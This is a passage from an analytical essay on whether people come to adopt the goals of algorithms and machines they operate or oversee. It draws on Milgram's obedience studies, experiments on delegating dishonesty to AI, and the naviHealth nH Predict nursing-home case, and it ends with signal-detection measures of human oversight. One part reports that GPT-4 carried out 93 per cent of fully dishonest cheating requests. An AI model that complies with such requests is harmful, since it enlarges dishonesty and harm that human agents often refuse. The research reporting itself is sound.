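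In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, the participant only read out the test while a partner pressed the shock switch, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. The partner's role is closest to that of an automated system, because he delivered the harm while the participant kept the process going. The partner was an actor who obeyed without fuss, so participants may have followed his example. But in another version, two actors urged the participant to obey while the participant still gave the shocks, and 29 of 40 went to the end, so not having to press the switch probably mattered too. Participants who had only read the test told Milgram that the man at the switch was responsible.

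Milgram offers several explanations for the effect of distance, involving different parts of the warehouse manager's rule. Seeing the learner in pain may make participants feel his pain as well as know about it, which would raise h, the weight on harm. It may also keep them from forgetting him. One participant in the most distant version remarked that "you really begin to forget that there's a guy out there". Forgetting him has the same effect as setting p to zero. Participants may also feel ashamed when the learner can watch them, which lowers s. Finally, a learner in the same room is a possible ally against the experimenter.

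The participant's relationship with the victim may matter as well as the distance between them. In a note from March 1962, quoted in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition*, Milgram wrote that a learner who comes closer "becomes a real person, acquires a face". When the learner was the participant's friend or relative, only 3 of 20 participants continued to the end of the shock series. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, tested a weaker bond in a version that stopped at 150 volts. Of the 40 participants who first taught the learner the material, 31 pressed all ten switches, compared with 36 of the 40 who only tested him. That difference could be due to chance, but the participants who had taught him needed significantly more prompting.

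Milgram ran the versions of his experiment at different times and compared the results afterwards, as Tomasz Grzyb points out in Medical Xpress (2024), so something besides distance may have changed. If distance did cause the difference in obedience, it affected people within minutes, and they had not grown attached to any output. A warehouse manager who approves a faster line speed from an office might refuse it while standing beside the people lifting the parcels.

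### Absorbed in the procedure

Milgram thought that participants continued partly because the procedure absorbed them. They read the word pairs very carefully and wanted to perform well, and their moral concern narrowed as they did so. They left the experimenter to set the goals and judge whether the work was right. In what Milgram called the *agentic state*, people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. They still feel pride and shame, depending on how well they serve the authority.

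Milgram also noticed that people can treat a human plan as if nobody had made it. When the experimenter said that the experiment required them to continue, participants did not ask whose experiment it was. One kept repeating, "It's got to go on." An operator could likewise think of a production target as a requirement of the system rather than a manager's decision, which the manager could change.

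On this account, participants comply and stop paying attention to the victim, but never take on the purpose of the experiment. They might be proud of reading clearly and have no opinion about whether punishment improves memory. This also differs from automation bias, because the shock generator produced no recommendations for them to trust.

The evidence for the agentic state is mixed. After the sessions, participants divided responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's account, acknowledge that fully obedient participants assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. They reply that people may have felt less responsible while pressing the switches than they did afterward.

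Recordings of the sessions raise another difficulty. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports on David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 tapes. For each shock, the teacher had to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants kept to this procedure throughout. They always pressed the switch, but they broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of their sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it.

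People who eventually refused had broken the procedure less often than those who obeyed, in 30.6 per cent of sequences. Part of this gap may exist because those who quit missed the later part of the session, when the protests were louder and violations more common. But the figure for obedient participants is hard to reconcile with the view that they were absorbed in doing the task well. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that they were devoted to research, since a memory test is worthless if the learner can't hear the questions. The experimenter rarely corrected these lapses, so participants may have been doing only what he insisted on. Or they may have been too upset to concentrate. Milgram (1963) had reported sweating, trembling, stuttering and nervous laughter, which suggests that the harm still troubled many of them.

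### Sharing the experiment's purpose

The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher see Milgram's participants as *engaged followers* rather than passive instruments. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals, and not with the learner. The participants knew they were causing harm but believed it served a good cause.

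Only this second account describes goal adoption. In the manager's rule, G is now scientific knowledge, and participants put a high weight on it without pay or threats. If they also feel that the learner is outside their group, h may be lower too. Milgram's instrument and Haslam and Reicher's follower press the same switches, but they would behave differently if the purpose disappeared. Suppose the experimenter admitted losing the evening's record sheets, which made the data useless, but asked the teacher to finish the session anyway. The instrument would carry on, but the follower would have no reason to.

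Nobody ran that test, so the evidence is less direct. Some of it comes from the four phrases the experimenter used to urge participants to continue. The more a phrase resembled an order, the less well it worked, and participants usually refused after the last one, in which they were told they had no choice. Alex Haslam and colleagues argue that a clearer order should have worked better if people were simply obeying. But the experimenter used the last phrase only after the other three had failed, so the people who heard it were already the most determined to stop. Grzyb and Dolinski add that this phrase contradicted an earlier promise that participants could withdraw. Haslam, Reicher and Birney also compared the phrases in their own experiment and found that the most effective was "The experiment requires that you continue." Grzyb and Dolinski object that this study took place online and that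 its participants harmed nobody.

For *Working Toward the Experimenter*, Reicher, Haslam and Smith had social psychologists and students judge how strongly a teacher would identify with the experimenter and with the learner in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment. More of Milgram's participants had gone to 450 volts in the versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter. However, the raters had to imagine the participants' reactions, and the social psychologists may well have known the results. Grzyb and Dolinski also point out that in one of the best-known versions, the social psychologists expected teachers to identify more with the learner, yet most teachers obeyed.

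In *'Happy to have been of service'* (2015), Haslam, Reicher and others examined replies that Milgram's participants wrote after the experiment, kept in Box 44 of Yale's Milgram collection. They were most struck by how glad people were to have taken part. They attribute this to the experimenter's success in persuading participants that they were contributing to a progressive enterprise. But participants wrote these replies after Milgram had told them the real purpose and that the learner was unharmed. They may have adopted the goal while at the switches, or only later, when it gave them a better way to think about what they had done.

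### Reasons given straight after the session

Milgram's team also recorded interviews with participants immediately after many sessions. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of these interviews, 46 with people who had given the maximum shock and 45 with people who had refused. Jarrett (2017) summarises the reasons the obedient participants gave in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*. Many gave more than one reason.

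| Reason | Share who gave it at least once | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| The learner wasn't really being harmed | 72% | belief |
| They were following instructions | just under 60% | compliance |
| The experiment was important | under 25% | possible goal adoption |
| They had agreed to do it for the money | about 10% | compliance |

Only six people in the 91 interviews used the word "science" or "scientific". Hollander and Turowetz conclude that commitment to science was not why most participants continued.

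Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, reply that the interviews put people on the defensive. Someone who has to account for having just shocked a screaming man will deny hurting him before discussing the value of research. This is a reasonable point, and the 25 per cent figure could therefore be too low. Haslam and Reicher also argue that participants' trust in the experimenter to prevent serious harm may itself be a sign that they shared an identity with him.

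Even if that is true, it changes what the theory explains. A participant who trusts the experimenter to keep the learner safe estimates that p is low. Shared identity may have led to that estimate, but the participant has changed a belief and may put no extra weight on science. If so, a participant who found out that the learner was in danger should stop. In *Multiple compliant processes* (2018), Hollander and Turowetz accept engaged followership as one explanation among several, but doubt that it was as common as Haslam and Reicher think.

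When Milgram asked participants, they overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, according to an article in Scientific American. This need not contradict the interviews, because a person can believe the shocks are real and still expect no serious injury. The experimenter encouraged that expectation by telling anyone who asked that the shocks might be painful but caused no permanent damage.

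### Tests of the shared purpose

The version in which the experimenter left the room works like the second of the four tests, because it removed the person whose disapproval participants might have feared. The share who went to 450 volts fell to 22.5 per cent, from 62.5 per cent in the comparable version where he stayed. People who had made the research their own goal should have been willing to finish it alone. Alex Haslam and colleagues answer that participants identify less with an experimenter who isn't there. Their commitment would then be what Kelman called identification, which fades when the person stops thinking about the relationship.

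A simpler explanation is that people find it hard to defy someone to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that divides the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter. An average of 54.6 per cent of participants went to the end when it did, compared with 11.3 per cent when it didn't. Avoiding an embarrassing scene is a personal reward, part of s.

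The experimenter seems to have made almost no attempt to act as a motivating leader, according to an analysis of 140 sessions described by Medical Xpress (2021). When he did offer arguments, they tended to make people leave at once.

More recent experiments have varied the study's stated purpose or measured how attached participants were to it. Grzyb and Dolinski report that participants obeyed just as often when the study was presented as a marketing test as when it was presented as scientific. If participants continued mainly because they shared the goals of science, more of them should have refused in the marketing version, unless people can identify with marketing just as readily.

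Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, used real but mildly painful shocks, so participants could not assume the victim was acting. On each trial, an experimenter told participants whether to shock another person. Le and Caspar then divided participants by how strongly they identified with the experimenter, and the two groups refused orders at similar rates. The experiment measured identification rather than manipulating it, and a mild shock is easier to justify than 450 volts. But if participants were engaged followers, those who identified more with the experimenter should still have refused less often.

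Some people say they continued for the research. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, which also used real shocks, participants who had never chosen to disobey explained why. They mentioned science 31 times out of 70, for example saying they didn't want to bias the study. Others said it was normal to follow an order, or that the pain was bearable. Goal adoption therefore probably explains some of the obedience in these experiments, but on present evidence not most of it.

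Participants may also have come to care less about the victim without adopting any goal. Milgram found that many of them disparaged the learner after shocking him, saying, for example, that he was so stupid and stubborn that he deserved it. Milgram thought they needed to see the man as unworthy because of what they had done to him. This resembles Chen and Gesche's explanation of why advisers kept favouring the risky gamble after the bonus had gone. If both explanations are right, a manager who approves harmful settings only to please a supervisor could still end up with a lower h. But Milgram did not measure what participants thought of the learner beforehand or report how long their contempt lasted.

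### Telling a machine what to do

Milgram's participants carried out someone else's instructions, while Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who gave instructions for a machine to carry out. Their first experiment used a standard test of honesty in which participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

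Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report die rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote an explicit rule for each possible roll, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 2. Others trained the machine by choosing a set of examples from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

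| How participants reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | reporting every roll correctly | about 95% |
| By writing rules | a correct rule for every roll | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | picking the honest examples | about 50% |
| By turning a dial | choosing "maximize accuracy" | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, participants could report the rolls themselves or use the machine. The results for those who chose the machine were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

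The measure somewhat overstates dishonesty with the dial. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time, close to the actual figure. Random choices would also have put only about 14 per cent of people at the profit end, but between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose full cheating, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Köbis and colleagues also found the same overall pattern when they analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they changed the dial's labels.

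### The cost of saying it outright

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by the *moral cost* of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has spelled out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only asked for more money and left the method to the machine. The vaguer instruction makes dishonesty less uncomfortable because it provides *plausible deniability*.

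In the manager's rule, feeling bad about giving an instruction counts as a negative s. Suppose the warehouse manager values a faster setting at 130 and counts the expected strain on workers as a loss of 120. Writing an instruction to keep the line at full speed even when people complain of pain would feel bad enough to subtract 15 from the gain. That leaves 115, which is less than 120, so the manager refuses. If the software instead offers a dial from "comfort" to "output", turning it might subtract only 5. That leaves 125, so the manager approves more strain while caring about parcels and workers exactly as before.

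Random assignment supports this reading. The four groups should have cared equally about honesty at the start, and using a dial for a few minutes is unlikely to have changed that. The groups differed in how plainly they had to state what they wanted.

Some of the study's other results fit the explanation less well. About half of the participants chose to delegate whichever method was available, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when the machine offered more deniability. They also asked about guilt and other moral emotions, and found no clear pattern. They had not expected honesty to fall from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules, who could hardly deny what they had asked for. Perhaps it is easier to write a dishonest rule once than to enter one false number after another.

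The study also doesn't directly test whether operators adopt a system's goal. Participants chose their own goal, which was to profit, and nobody worked with the machine long enough to absorb an objective from it. The false reports hurt no visible victim, since the money came from the researchers.

### Cheating a charity

Köbis and colleagues next let people give instructions in ordinary language. In the die-roll task, 390 participants wrote one set of instructions for a human agent and another for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, about the same share as with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. So the high rates of cheating in the earlier experiments came with particular ways of controlling the machine, not with machines in general.

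The agents' behaviour differed far more. The press release reports that human agents carried out 42 per cent of the fully dishonest requests, although they stood to earn a bonus for doing so, while GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. Later models in the study behaved similarly, though all of them are now old. People often refuse when someone asks them to do harm, but these machines usually complied. Automation could increase harm in this way even if every operator's values stayed the same.

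In a tax task, underreporting income also took money from others. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross, a charity that most of them strongly supported. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent. The difference is statistically reliable but small, costing the Red Cross about 0.7 cents per dollar earned. Independent readers noticed no difference between the instructions for machines and those for people.

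Köbis and colleagues did not combine the dial with the tax task, so we don't know whether people would turn a dial as far towards profit if a charity lost money, or if somebody they could see got hurt. Milgram's results suggest that many people would turn it less far if they could see the victim.

### Instructions from an AI supervisor

Software can also give people instructions, as the experimenter did in Milgram's studies. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) found that employees are less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This fits the idea that Milgram's participants obeyed to avoid a confrontation, since refusing a program isn't rude. It fits less well with Milgram's remarks about people who yield to an impersonal demand, although his participants had a man in the room making that demand on the experiment's behalf.

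The finding makes it less likely that the warehouse manager approves faster settings out of obedience to the software. But the software is rarely the only authority. A manager who would overrule a program may still worry about explaining the decision to the supervisor who bought it. The software's proposals are also unlikely to look unethical. A manager might well refuse an instruction to deceive a customer, but a line speed 2 per cent higher than last week's looks like an ordinary adjustment, much as each of Milgram's switches was only 15 volts above the one before.

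## Workers held to an algorithm's predictions: nH Predict

About 1,500 care coordinators in the United States do a job comparable to that of the hypothetical warehouse manager. They work for naviHealth, a company that manages patients' nursing-home stays for health insurers, and use an algorithm called nH Predict that estimates how long each patient will stay. Unlike the garment workers, who chased their live figures although nobody made them, the coordinators were expected by their managers to keep stays to the algorithm's estimate, according to internal documents and former employees, and patients bore the consequences if it was too low.

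### From a prediction to a refusal

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. About half of those eligible belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. Traditional Medicare typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Medicare Advantage insurers are supposed to cover the same services, but they save money when patients go home sooner. NaviHealth offered to manage patients' care for 60 to 90 days after they left hospital, in return for a share of the savings. In 2020 it became part of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer.

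Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, watched a coordinator use nH Predict for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and diabetes. The coordinator entered his medical problems and answered questions about his abilities, such as whether he could eat with a spoon or understand a newspaper. The algorithm also uses a patient's age and living situation. It searches a database of six million earlier patients for similar people, then estimates the length of stay (17 days for this man), the hours of therapy and the help the patient will need afterwards.

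The estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may not be how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told the reporters that some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay or have poor insurance. NaviHealth has not published any study of the tool's accuracy.

In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of nursing home care. Her insurer, a naviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or reach the bathroom alone. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth doctor had cited the estimate in arguing that she had recovered enough for her coverage to end. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that it owed her for over three weeks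 of care. The case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn declarations filed with it describe the division of labour between coordinators and medical directors. Coordinators are nurses and therapists who deal with patients, families and nursing homes. They use nH Predict to plan discharges and to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies for cover. At the review, a coordinator can approve a longer stay. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors, and only they can refuse payment. According to the company, the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

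Former coordinators told Ross and Herman that most of their requests for longer stays failed, although according to the company they could have approved those stays themselves. The reporters also found that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm had projected.

### Four hours, or four and a half days

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, coordinators' target for 2022 was to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days. For 2023 the target was less than 1 per cent. For Walter's predicted 16.6 days, 3 per cent is about twelve hours and 1 per cent is about four, so the 2023 target would have been absurdly precise if applied to one patient.

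The 1 percent margin applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If nH Predict predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for up to 101 days in total. The coordinator whom the reporters watched had 27 patients. If each had a prediction of 16.6 days, the total would be 448.2 days and the margin about four and a half days. A single patient who stayed an extra week would exceed that margin unless others left early.

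The 2023 total also included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention these. If they counted like any other stay, a patient with a prediction of 16.6 days who went back to hospital on day four would have given the coordinator another 12.6 days to spare. The move from 3 to 1 per cent may therefore have been a smaller tightening than it appears. Coordinators would also have received credit for a patient's relapse, just as they would for a quick recovery.

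A naviHealth spokesperson told the reporters that the target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look into the reasons if coordinators missed it, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. However, one of the documents listed the target among a single coordinator's goals for the year.

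### Protests and discipline

Employees were objecting before these targets existed. In internal messages from 2021, coordinators complained that medical reviewers were cutting off patients whom they had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told staff to keep documenting their cases. Former employees said managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly sought longer stays for patients needed retraining.

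Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former coordinator, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. When a man recovering from knee surgery couldn't climb the stairs in his home, a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision. Milgram's participants said something similar when a partner pressed the switch.

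Managers also gave coordinators arguments to use. If a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave, one training document told them to reply that the prediction was based on comparable patients across the country. It added, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

### What is alleged and what is established

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from its predictions. The complaint cites STAT's reporting for the 1 per cent target and the discipline, so it does not independently confirm either.

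The complaint also claims that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), this figure was still circulating on social media in September 2026. To support it, the complaint alleges that patients or their representatives win over 90 per cent of their appeals against refusals. But it also estimates that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Those who do may have unusually strong cases, so we can't infer from their success rate how often the predictions are wrong.

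UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the paragraphs about the target, discipline and replacing doctors, but doesn't specify which parts are false. Since the spokesperson had already discussed the 1 per cent target with reporters, the dispute is probably about how managers used it.

| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
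| Coordinators had a 1 per cent target in 2023 | Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman | The company called it one of several measures |
| Coordinators who missed it risked dismissal | Former employees' accounts | The company denies it |
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of doctors | Allegation in the lawsuit | The company denies it, and the court has not ruled |
| Walter's insurer stopped paying without good reason | A federal judge's ruling | A finding about one patient |
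| UnitedHealthcare's refusals of this kind of care more than doubled after 2019 | A US Senate investigation | A finding by Senate staff, not by a court |

The Senate figure can't isolate the algorithm's effect, because UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's services and nH Predict at the same time, in July 2019.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws the suit relied on. Two contract claims survived, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required the company to hand over many internal documents, but left for later the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. The company had until 29 April to comply, according to InsuranceNewsNet's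 *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

The case is still far from trial. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed since. At a hearing on 1 September, recorded in the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month, asked both sides to propose other changes, and let UnitedHealth add a defence against the plaintiffs' argument that they had overpaid for their insurance.

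### Did anyone adopt the prediction?

By the four tests set out at the start, the employees who protested complied with the algorithm's prediction without adopting it as their own standard. They knew their patients' condition, thought the harm was serious and argued for longer stays at some risk to themselves. Fear for their jobs is enough to explain why they gave in. Lynch still condemned the practice after she had left naviHealth, when the company could no longer discipline her.

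We can't infer from the protests what other employees thought. Ross and Herman interviewed five former employees for one article and three for another, out of a workforce that now includes about 1,500 coordinators who review nursing-home stays. Employees who were content with the predictions had less reason to talk to a reporter.

One former coordinator supported the algorithm because it was meant to get patients home sooner, where most want to be and where they are less likely to catch infections. This is the closest the published testimony comes to goal adoption, but it is weak evidence. The coordinator approved of shorter stays because they seemed good for patients, and did not claim that the predicted date was right for each of them. The coordinator also said of the managers, "They definitely wanted you to be conscious of the predicted discharge date", which sounds like a description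 of the managers' goal rather than the coordinator's own.

Supervisors seem to have treated the prediction as the standard. When patients appealed, supervisors asked coordinators what had gone wrong and why the patient wasn't ready to go home. But nobody has reported what supervisors thought privately, and they may have had targets of their own. The doctor who cited 16.6 days in Walter's case may have trusted the figure too much, which would be automation bias.

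A coordinator could also come to believe that the predictions were accurate by working with them. If naviHealth stops paying on day 17, many patients will leave on about day 17, and the prediction will look correct. Staff told the reporters that they didn't always learn what happened to patients afterwards, so they would see apparent successes more often than relapses. This would be a change in belief, close to surrogation, with the length of past stays standing in for recovery. Telling these coordinators that some earlier patients had left because their money ran out should then change their decisions, but it wouldn't change the decisions of coordinators who had come to value short stays for their own sake.

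How coordinators used their margin could also help show whether they had adopted short stays as a goal. Suppose ten patients have predictions totalling 100 days, and some of them recover quickly and leave eight days early between them. The others can now stay nine days longer than predicted without taking the total above 101. A coordinator who worries about patients but fears missing the target would use those days for the sickest. One who had adopted short stays as a goal would leave them unused, and so would one who believed that every prediction was right. A coordinator with 40 patients might also leave them unused, for lack of time to argue for anyone.

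NaviHealth once removed a similar pressure in a different part of its business. Until November 2023, strict rules stopped frontline staff from approving nursing-home care before admission for several groups of patients. Managers then abruptly withdrew the rules. One employee told Ross and Herman that colleagues were baffled to be free to approve care after managers had "tied our hands so tight". That employee had evidently been following the rules without agreeing with them. Approval records from the following months could show how many others had done the same. Staff who had only complied should have started approving more patients at once, while those who had come to share the rules' purpose would have kept sending the same cases to the doctors. But the reporters had no such records, and naviHealth said it did not know its own denial rates.

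### How turnover can align a workforce

A company can bring its staff's decisions into line with an algorithm without changing anyone's values if the employees who disagree with the algorithm leave faster than the rest.

Suppose 100 coordinators handle patients who seem unready to leave on the predicted date. Half are strict and refer 90 per cent of these patients for a possible refusal. The other half are lenient and refer 40 per cent, so the average is 65 per cent. Each year 10 per cent of the strict coordinators leave, compared with 30 per cent of the lenient ones, because managers dismiss them or they can't bear the work. Half of the replacements are strict and half are lenient. After three years, about 62 of the 100 coordinators are strict and the average has risen to 71 per cent. Eventually the workforce settles at 75 strict and 25 lenient, with an average of 77.5 per cent.

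Nobody in this example has changed their mind or their behaviour. If the threat of dismissal also pushes the remaining lenient coordinators to refer 70 per cent of their cases, the average referral rate reaches 85 per cent. An outsider who saw only the rise from 65 to 85 per cent could easily conclude that the coordinators had come to share the algorithm's standard.

Growth can have a similar effect. Former staff told Ross and Herman that naviHealth hired many more clinicians after the 2020 purchase and standardised their training. The recruits had never worked under the earlier, looser arrangements, so they had less to compare the predictions with. Some may have accepted the predicted date as normal from their first week, which would shift attitudes across the workforce without anyone changing their mind.

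How much of this happened at naviHealth is unknown. Lynch is the only dismissed coordinator the reporters name, and they do not say how many people resigned or lost their jobs over the target. The pressure also did not make coordinators conform completely. An internal presentation showed that the coordinators it covered met the 1 per cent target early in 2023 but rose above it in the summer.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same coordinators over several years and compare their decisions on similar patients. If each person's decisions stayed the same while the average became stricter, turnover would explain the change. If individuals became stricter when the target tightened and relaxed when it was lifted, they would be complying with it. Researchers would have reason to suspect goal adoption only if coordinators stayed strict after the target was lifted,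 and even then the coordinators might just have come to trust the predictions.

The lawsuit could produce some of the necessary records. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on coordinators' performance, pay and discipline going back to November 2017, several years before the percentage targets that the reporters found. But coordinators' reasons for leaving may be hard to recover. According to a declaration filed with the February memorandum, UnitedHealth Group records departures under broad codes such as "voluntary" or "involuntary", and managers' notes are not part of the personnel file. A coordinator who resigned rather than send another patient home too early would probably appear in the company's records only as a voluntary departure.

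## Whether human overseers keep a standard of their own

The naviHealth coordinators who protested could compare the algorithm's date with what they knew of the patient, such as whether she could dress herself. An overseer who judges a system only by its own objective has no such comparison to make. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) worry that people who treat an AI system's output as neutral information may unknowingly import the values built into it. They also warn that human review can become a rubber stamp when the machine supplies both the options and the default. They present no new data, but their worries suggest an argument that goal adoption would weaken human oversight of AI:

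1. Watching a system is enough to make a person pick up its objective.
2. The overseer then wants more evidence of harm before stepping in.
3. The overseer doesn't notice this change.
4. The old standard doesn't return between sessions.
5. Oversight needs a standard that is independent of the system.

If all five premises are true, an overseer could keep the full right to say no but use it less and less, even though the harm stayed the same and nobody ordered them to. But overseers who noticed the change could correct for it, and if their old standard returned by the next day, an employer could limit the damage with shorter shifts.

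### Picking up a goal by watching

Psychologists call automatically adopting a goal that someone else seems to be pursuing *goal contagion*. Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004), in *Goal Contagion*, first tested it on 83 Dutch students, who had 30 seconds to read a story about a man planning a holiday with friends. In one version he first went to work on a farm, and in the other he did voluntary work. Neither version mentioned earning money, but in a pilot test 18 of 20 people who read the farm version said he wanted to earn money, compared with 1 of 19 who read the other.

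The students then did a short mouse-clicking task, knowing they could earn money in a second task if there was time left. Aarts and colleagues took the students' speed as a sign of how much they wanted the money. Clicking a mouse is nothing like farm work, so students who hurried were not just copying the man's behaviour. Over three studies, which also covered the goal of casual sex, people seemed to pick up the goal and persist in it. The effect was stronger in those who already needed money.

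In three further studies, however, people did not adopt a goal when the person in the story pursued it in an unacceptable way, because this made the goal itself less attractive. An overseer who saw a system hurting people might therefore find its objective less attractive, but someone watching the warehouse screen would not see any injuries.

Later research has made goal contagion look much weaker. Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues (2021), in *Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?*, combined 48 results from 4,751 participants and found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. But the average was 0.42 in ordinary published studies and −0.01 in unpublished studies and registered reports, for which reviewers assess the plan before anyone collects data. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated the true effect at around 0.15,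 though some of their estimates were compatible with zero. At 0.15, about 20 people would have to observe a goal for one to be influenced by it. The unpublished studies came from Brohmer and colleagues' own laboratory, and some used other goals, such as exercise, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap.

People can also understand a goal without adopting it. In the experiments reported in *Inspired to Lend a Hand?*, observers recognised that someone was trying to help but did not help when they had the chance. *The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion* reports preregistered studies in which people seemed more likely to adopt another person's goal when they felt close to that person. If closeness matters, people are unlikely to adopt goals from a machine such as a sorting line.

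Nobody seems to have tested goal contagion with a machine. It may be possible, because people readily attribute goals even to geometric shapes that move as if they were interacting. The nearest experiment, *The robot made me do it* (2020), tested whether a robot can change how much risk people take. Participants earned money by pumping up a balloon, at the risk of bursting it. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, those whom a humanoid robot encouraged pumped more, burst more balloons and earned more. Those who only had the robot beside them took no more risk than people without one. The encouragement may simply have worked as useful advice, since the people who followed it earned more.

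Overseers rarely have to infer a system's objective, because they are told it or see it on a screen. Brohmer and colleagues left out studies that stated the goal outright, so their results don't rule out an effect of a displayed target. Many of the Indian garment workers adopted an output figure that carried no reward, which is better evidence that displaying a target can work. But they were producing the output themselves, and it is still unknown whether someone who only watches a machine produce it would come to care about the figure.

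### The point at which an overseer steps in

Signal detection theory gives a way to measure whether an overseer's standard has moved. It separates *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell harmful settings from harmless ones, from the *decision criterion*, which is how much evidence of harm the person requires before stopping the line. Researchers calculate both from the share of harmful settings the overseer stops, H, and the share of harmless settings the overseer stops needlessly, F:

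d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity is d′ and the criterion is c. Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. An overseer with a higher c wants more evidence before stepping in.

Suppose a safety officer at the warehouse has these results in the first month and a year later:

| | Harmful settings stopped | Harmless settings stopped | d′ | c |
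|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| A year later | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

The officer can tell harmful settings from harmless ones as well as before, but now lets through 31 per cent of the harmful ones instead of 16. This change is hard to see in the overall share of correct decisions. If half of all settings are harmful, that share falls only from 84 to 81 per cent. If one in ten is harmful, it rises from 84 to about 91 per cent, so the officer appears to have improved.

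A change in the criterion doesn't show that the officer has adopted the system's goal, because beliefs affect it too. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should set it at

c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed harm) ]

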